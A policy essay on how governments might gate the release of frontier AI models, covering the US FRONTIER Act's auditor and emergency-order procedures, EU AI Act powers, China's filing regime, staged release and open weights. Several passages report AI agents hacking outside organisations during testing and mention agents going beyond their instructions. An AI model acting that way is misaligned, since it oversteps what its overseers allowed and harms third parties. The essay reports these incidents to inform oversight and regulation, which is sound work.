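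Suppose a regulator finishes four reviews in five on time. One model in five will then launch before its review is finished if silence counts as consent, or launch late if release needs approval. Officials can also abuse either rule by doing nothing. They could let a friendly company's model launch under the first rule, or keep a disfavoured company waiting for months under the second without giving a reason it could challenge.

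A rule that requires approval before release needs a deadline after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision. If release is allowed unless someone objects in time, the review period needs to pause while the developer withholds evidence. Otherwise, companies will hold back important files until just before the period ends.

A mixed system seems best while the tests are still immature. Most high-capability models could launch unless the regulator objected within the audit window. Developers would need approval to publish a high-capability model's weights, since nobody can undo that, or to release a model whose safeguards the auditor had found inadequate. The regulator would also need the power to stop any model after release, because some dangers will appear only in use.

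### How safe is safe enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors (IVOs) would weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. The result is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows.

Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring $20 billion of benefits, and that a pandemic it helped to cause would kill a million people. At about $13 million per life, roughly the figure that the US Department of Transportation used in 2023, the deaths would count as a loss of $13 trillion. An auditor who puts the chance of such a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 gets an expected loss of $1.3 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 gets $130 billion and fails it. The verdict changes at about 1 in 650, and no existing test can show whether the true chance is above or below that.

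The test also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. If a company doubled the benefits by finding more customers, the acceptable risk would double too, even though the people exposed to a pandemic might never use the product. And the result doesn't depend on whether a cheap improvement is available. A $10 million filter might halve the expected loss of $1.3 billion, but a model with $20 billion of benefits passes without it. Under the bill, auditors are to recommend only the corrective actions "necessary" to reach the acceptable level.

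A fixed limit would avoid both problems. American aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely unlikely, which engineers usually take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours. An AI law might limit a model's chance of contributing to more than 1,000 deaths to 1 in 10,000 per year. The limit would be the same for every company and wouldn't loosen if a model sold better. However, it could block a model likely to save far more people than it endangered. Auditors would also be comparing a guess with a precise number, because they lack the decades of data that aviation engineers have on how parts fail.

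Signatories to the Code of Practice judge risks mainly by measured levels of capability, so they mostly avoid having to estimate the chance of disaster. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards or, as necessary, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, then reassess the risk before going ahead. The Code's standard is the easiest of these standards to apply, because a tester can observe whether novices finish a laboratory task with a model's help, but its weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria.

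A mandatory scheme could keep the Code's structure and have the regulator set the levels. For instance, the regulator might require a model that scores above a certain level in virology to have safeguards that withstand a week of expert attack. The regulator could weigh a model's benefits when deciding whether to grant an exception, such as for a model that only vaccine laboratories will use.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable, applied to one finding

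Suppose a very large developer's model is already on sale when its IVO reports that a team of biologists got past the virus filter in two days, and that the model then helped them through a step where novices usually fail. The IVO recommends a second filter, and identity checks for anyone who asks detailed questions about viruses. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, which is not law, the next month might go like this.

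| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| 15 March | 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do. It promises the filter by June and refuses the identity checks |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion that this plan is inadequate |
| 31 March | 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion |

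The model stays on sale throughout, despite the negative opinion. If the IVO later learns something that overturns an earlier finding, a faster timetable gives each side seven days to respond and requires a report to the Under Secretary by day 21.

The bill would fine very large developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking certain duties. These include hiring an IVO, giving it access, replying to its findings and publishing the results, but not making the fixes it recommends. In this example, the developer could file an honest report on 31 March saying it will do nothing about identity checks, and owe no fine under this clause. If it made the fix but filed the report ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about three hours.

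The developer would still face some pressure. The public would see a redacted version of the finding, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the fix. If the developer had promised identity checks in its safety framework, refusing them would also break a separate duty to follow the framework, with fines of the same size. The Under Secretary's rules could also specify when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalty clause doesn't mention breaches of those rules. Congress should add a deadline for carrying out fixes and a fine for missing it.

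#### Emergency orders

If the IVO concluded that the broken filter posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A risk could therefore be "present" today even if the harm were years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. Auditors would need to know which reading applies before deciding what to refer.

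The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order could apply to only some uses of a model. For example, the Secretary might block detailed answers about viruses for unverified users and leave other uses unrestricted.

Suppose the developer receives the order on 6 March. It has ten days to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on 16 March, the Secretary must decide by 15 April. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must give the developer all the information the order is based on. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the first review takes place inside the department that issued the order.

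The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, on 20 April, which leaves five days after the decision to issue a final order. If the Secretary decided a week late, the provisional order would already have lapsed. A final order requires a provisional order still in effect, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order based on the same facts, so the unrestricted model would go back on sale. Letting the provisional order continue until the Secretary decides would fix this, and a court could intervene if the delay became unreasonable.

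A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Violating any emergency order could cost up to $10 million per day, and people who wilfully break one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a distilled copy.

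Federal officials, including the president, could use only these means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make informal pressure like the administration's in June 2026 easier to challenge, though officials could cite another ground, such as export control.

All of this depends on an office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a fair complaint, since the Act creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions. The only money the Act provides comes from fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

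### The Senate draft and the executive order

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators are considering a more direct power. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

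No text had appeared by mid-September, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would get. The reported outline leaves open whether a company must wait for a decision before launching. If it doesn't have to wait, "blocking" a release might in practice mean withdrawing a model that is already public.

By contrast, the executive order of 2 June, which is in effect, doesn't authorise preclearance, so a developer may launch after the review regardless of what the officials found. To prevent a launch, officials would have to rely on persuasion or on some other law.

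### China's filing as a gate

China's system comes closest to approval, even though its name suggests notification. After the required security assessment, the company submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests on the service before passing the file to the central office. If the filing succeeds, the company receives a filing number. The process often takes months, and a company can't assume it has approval because it hasn't heard back. A business that builds its service on a model that has already been through the process usually has a simpler local registration.

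A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets thresholds for release. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions should be acceptable, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse. It should also refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, a sensible precaution against models that pass by refusing everything.

These pass marks suit censorship, where officials care about what most users see most of the time, but they would be far too low for catastrophic misuse. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. China's example shows that a government can run mandatory pre-release tests in a fast-moving industry, but not that such tests would work for the risks that concern American and European lawmakers.

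### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The EU AI Act lets the Commission intervene after a developer has made its own decision.

| Article | Power | Use reported by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since 24 August, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through appointed experts | None |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
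| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to reduce a risk and make the offer binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. *Article 101* allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

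*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure, and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. It lets the European Commission demand the model's weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which private auditors working on a developer's machines usually can't insist on.

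The regulation also gives the Commission something close to a power to block a release. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds on first inspection that a developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings. Articles 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures, so a developer ordered to hold back a valuable model would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

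The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its tone became sharper after the summer's hacking incidents. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

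In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Further questions in November covered how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

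On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

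Four months is too short to judge the system, but its pace so far would be too slow for a decision on release. The break-ins became public in July, and by early December the Commission was still reading answers. Its record with online platforms also suggests that it works slowly. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter urges the EU to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves. Building that capacity may matter more, since an order to withdraw a model has to withstand a challenge in court.

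### Releasing a model in stages

Regulators can also let developers release a model to some users before others. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access in this way in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

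The restriction had a reasonable basis. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If a model is good at exploiting known flaws, a few weeks' head start for defenders is worth having.

However, Anthropic chose who got the head start. It offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández mentions in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but it could have declined to. A company in that position can favour its customers, and a hospital it overlooks gets no protection. A mandatory scheme should let the regulator add defenders to the list, such as public utilities and the security agencies of allied countries.

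The FRONTIER Act would allow this kind of release without much supervision. A developer that deployed a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publishing its report on the model if it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment. The Secretary could also impose stages through an emergency order limiting a model to particular people or uses until specified safeguards are in place.

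Each stage of release should end with a decision on whether to open the next. A first stage without incidents is weak evidence for doing so, because its users were chosen because they are trusted, and their use reveals little about what criminals would do. It can reveal accidents, such as an agent going beyond its instructions. Before general release, an auditor should therefore try to break the safeguards that public users will face, which the trusted partners may never have encountered.

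### Appeals

A developer that thinks a decision is wrong needs a quick way to challenge it, because a three-month delay can use up most of a model's useful life. But it shouldn't be able to keep a dangerous model on sale just by filing a lawsuit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the federal district court in Washington could review a final emergency order, and filing a case wouldn't automatically suspend the order. The court could set the order aside if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious", which is a lenient test for the government. A developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so it might lose 45 days of sales because of an order that no judge ever reviewed.

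The European Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before fining it. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, including rivals' secrets, on terms that bar them from sharing the contents with the developer. When the Commission asks a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, the developer has the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page sets out. These generally include at least ten working days to respond, except in an emergency. The EU's courts can then review the decision, which stays in effect during the review unless a judge suspends it.

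Neither system gives the public a comparable right to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model on sale. The IVO would be well placed to challenge such a decision under the American bill, and Congress could let it ask for a written answer whenever the Secretary declines to act on a referral.

### Other countries and open weights

A developer can respond to a strict rule by launching somewhere else. The EU's powers cover any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but a company can choose not to offer its model in Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license its image-processing Llama 3.2 models to companies and individuals based in the EU. Withholding a model from Europe does little to protect Europeans from a pandemic or a cyberattack launched from another continent. The FRONTIER Act's orders would apply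 to a developer's affiliates and its foreign sales, but they would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States.

If countries accepted one another's audits, developers would have one less excuse for skipping a market. No such agreement exists for AI models. In medicine, American and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but still decide separately which drugs to approve. The same division would suit AI. A finding that a model completed none of 60 hacking tasks means the same in Brussels as in Washington, but a verdict that its benefits outweigh its risks depends on a standard the EU doesn't use. An international network of government evaluators that includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea is working on shared methods, according to Christoph. These would make test results easier to reuse.

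Under its independence rules, the European Commission has to consider any contract between an expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months when it appoints the expert to evaluate the developer's model. Every American IVO would have such a contract with the company it assessed, so the Commission might decline to appoint it. Officials could still read the IVO's report and repeat the most important tests.

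A regulator can do almost nothing to stop a model once its weights are public. Suppose 100,000 people download a model before the regulator orders its withdrawal, and 99% of them delete it. A thousand copies remain, and any of them can be copied thousands of times. Article 93 allows a recall, but in practice a recall could do little more than make the developer and the large hosting sites take down their files. A FRONTIER Act order would bind people who knew of it and acted together with the developer, but probably not a stranger with a copy on a home server.

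The decision to release open weights has to come before publication, and the regulator should assume that users will improve the model for years. Before publishing the weights, a developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months while auditors and outside researchers look for abilities that the first audit missed. If they found a dangerous one, the developer could still switch the model off.
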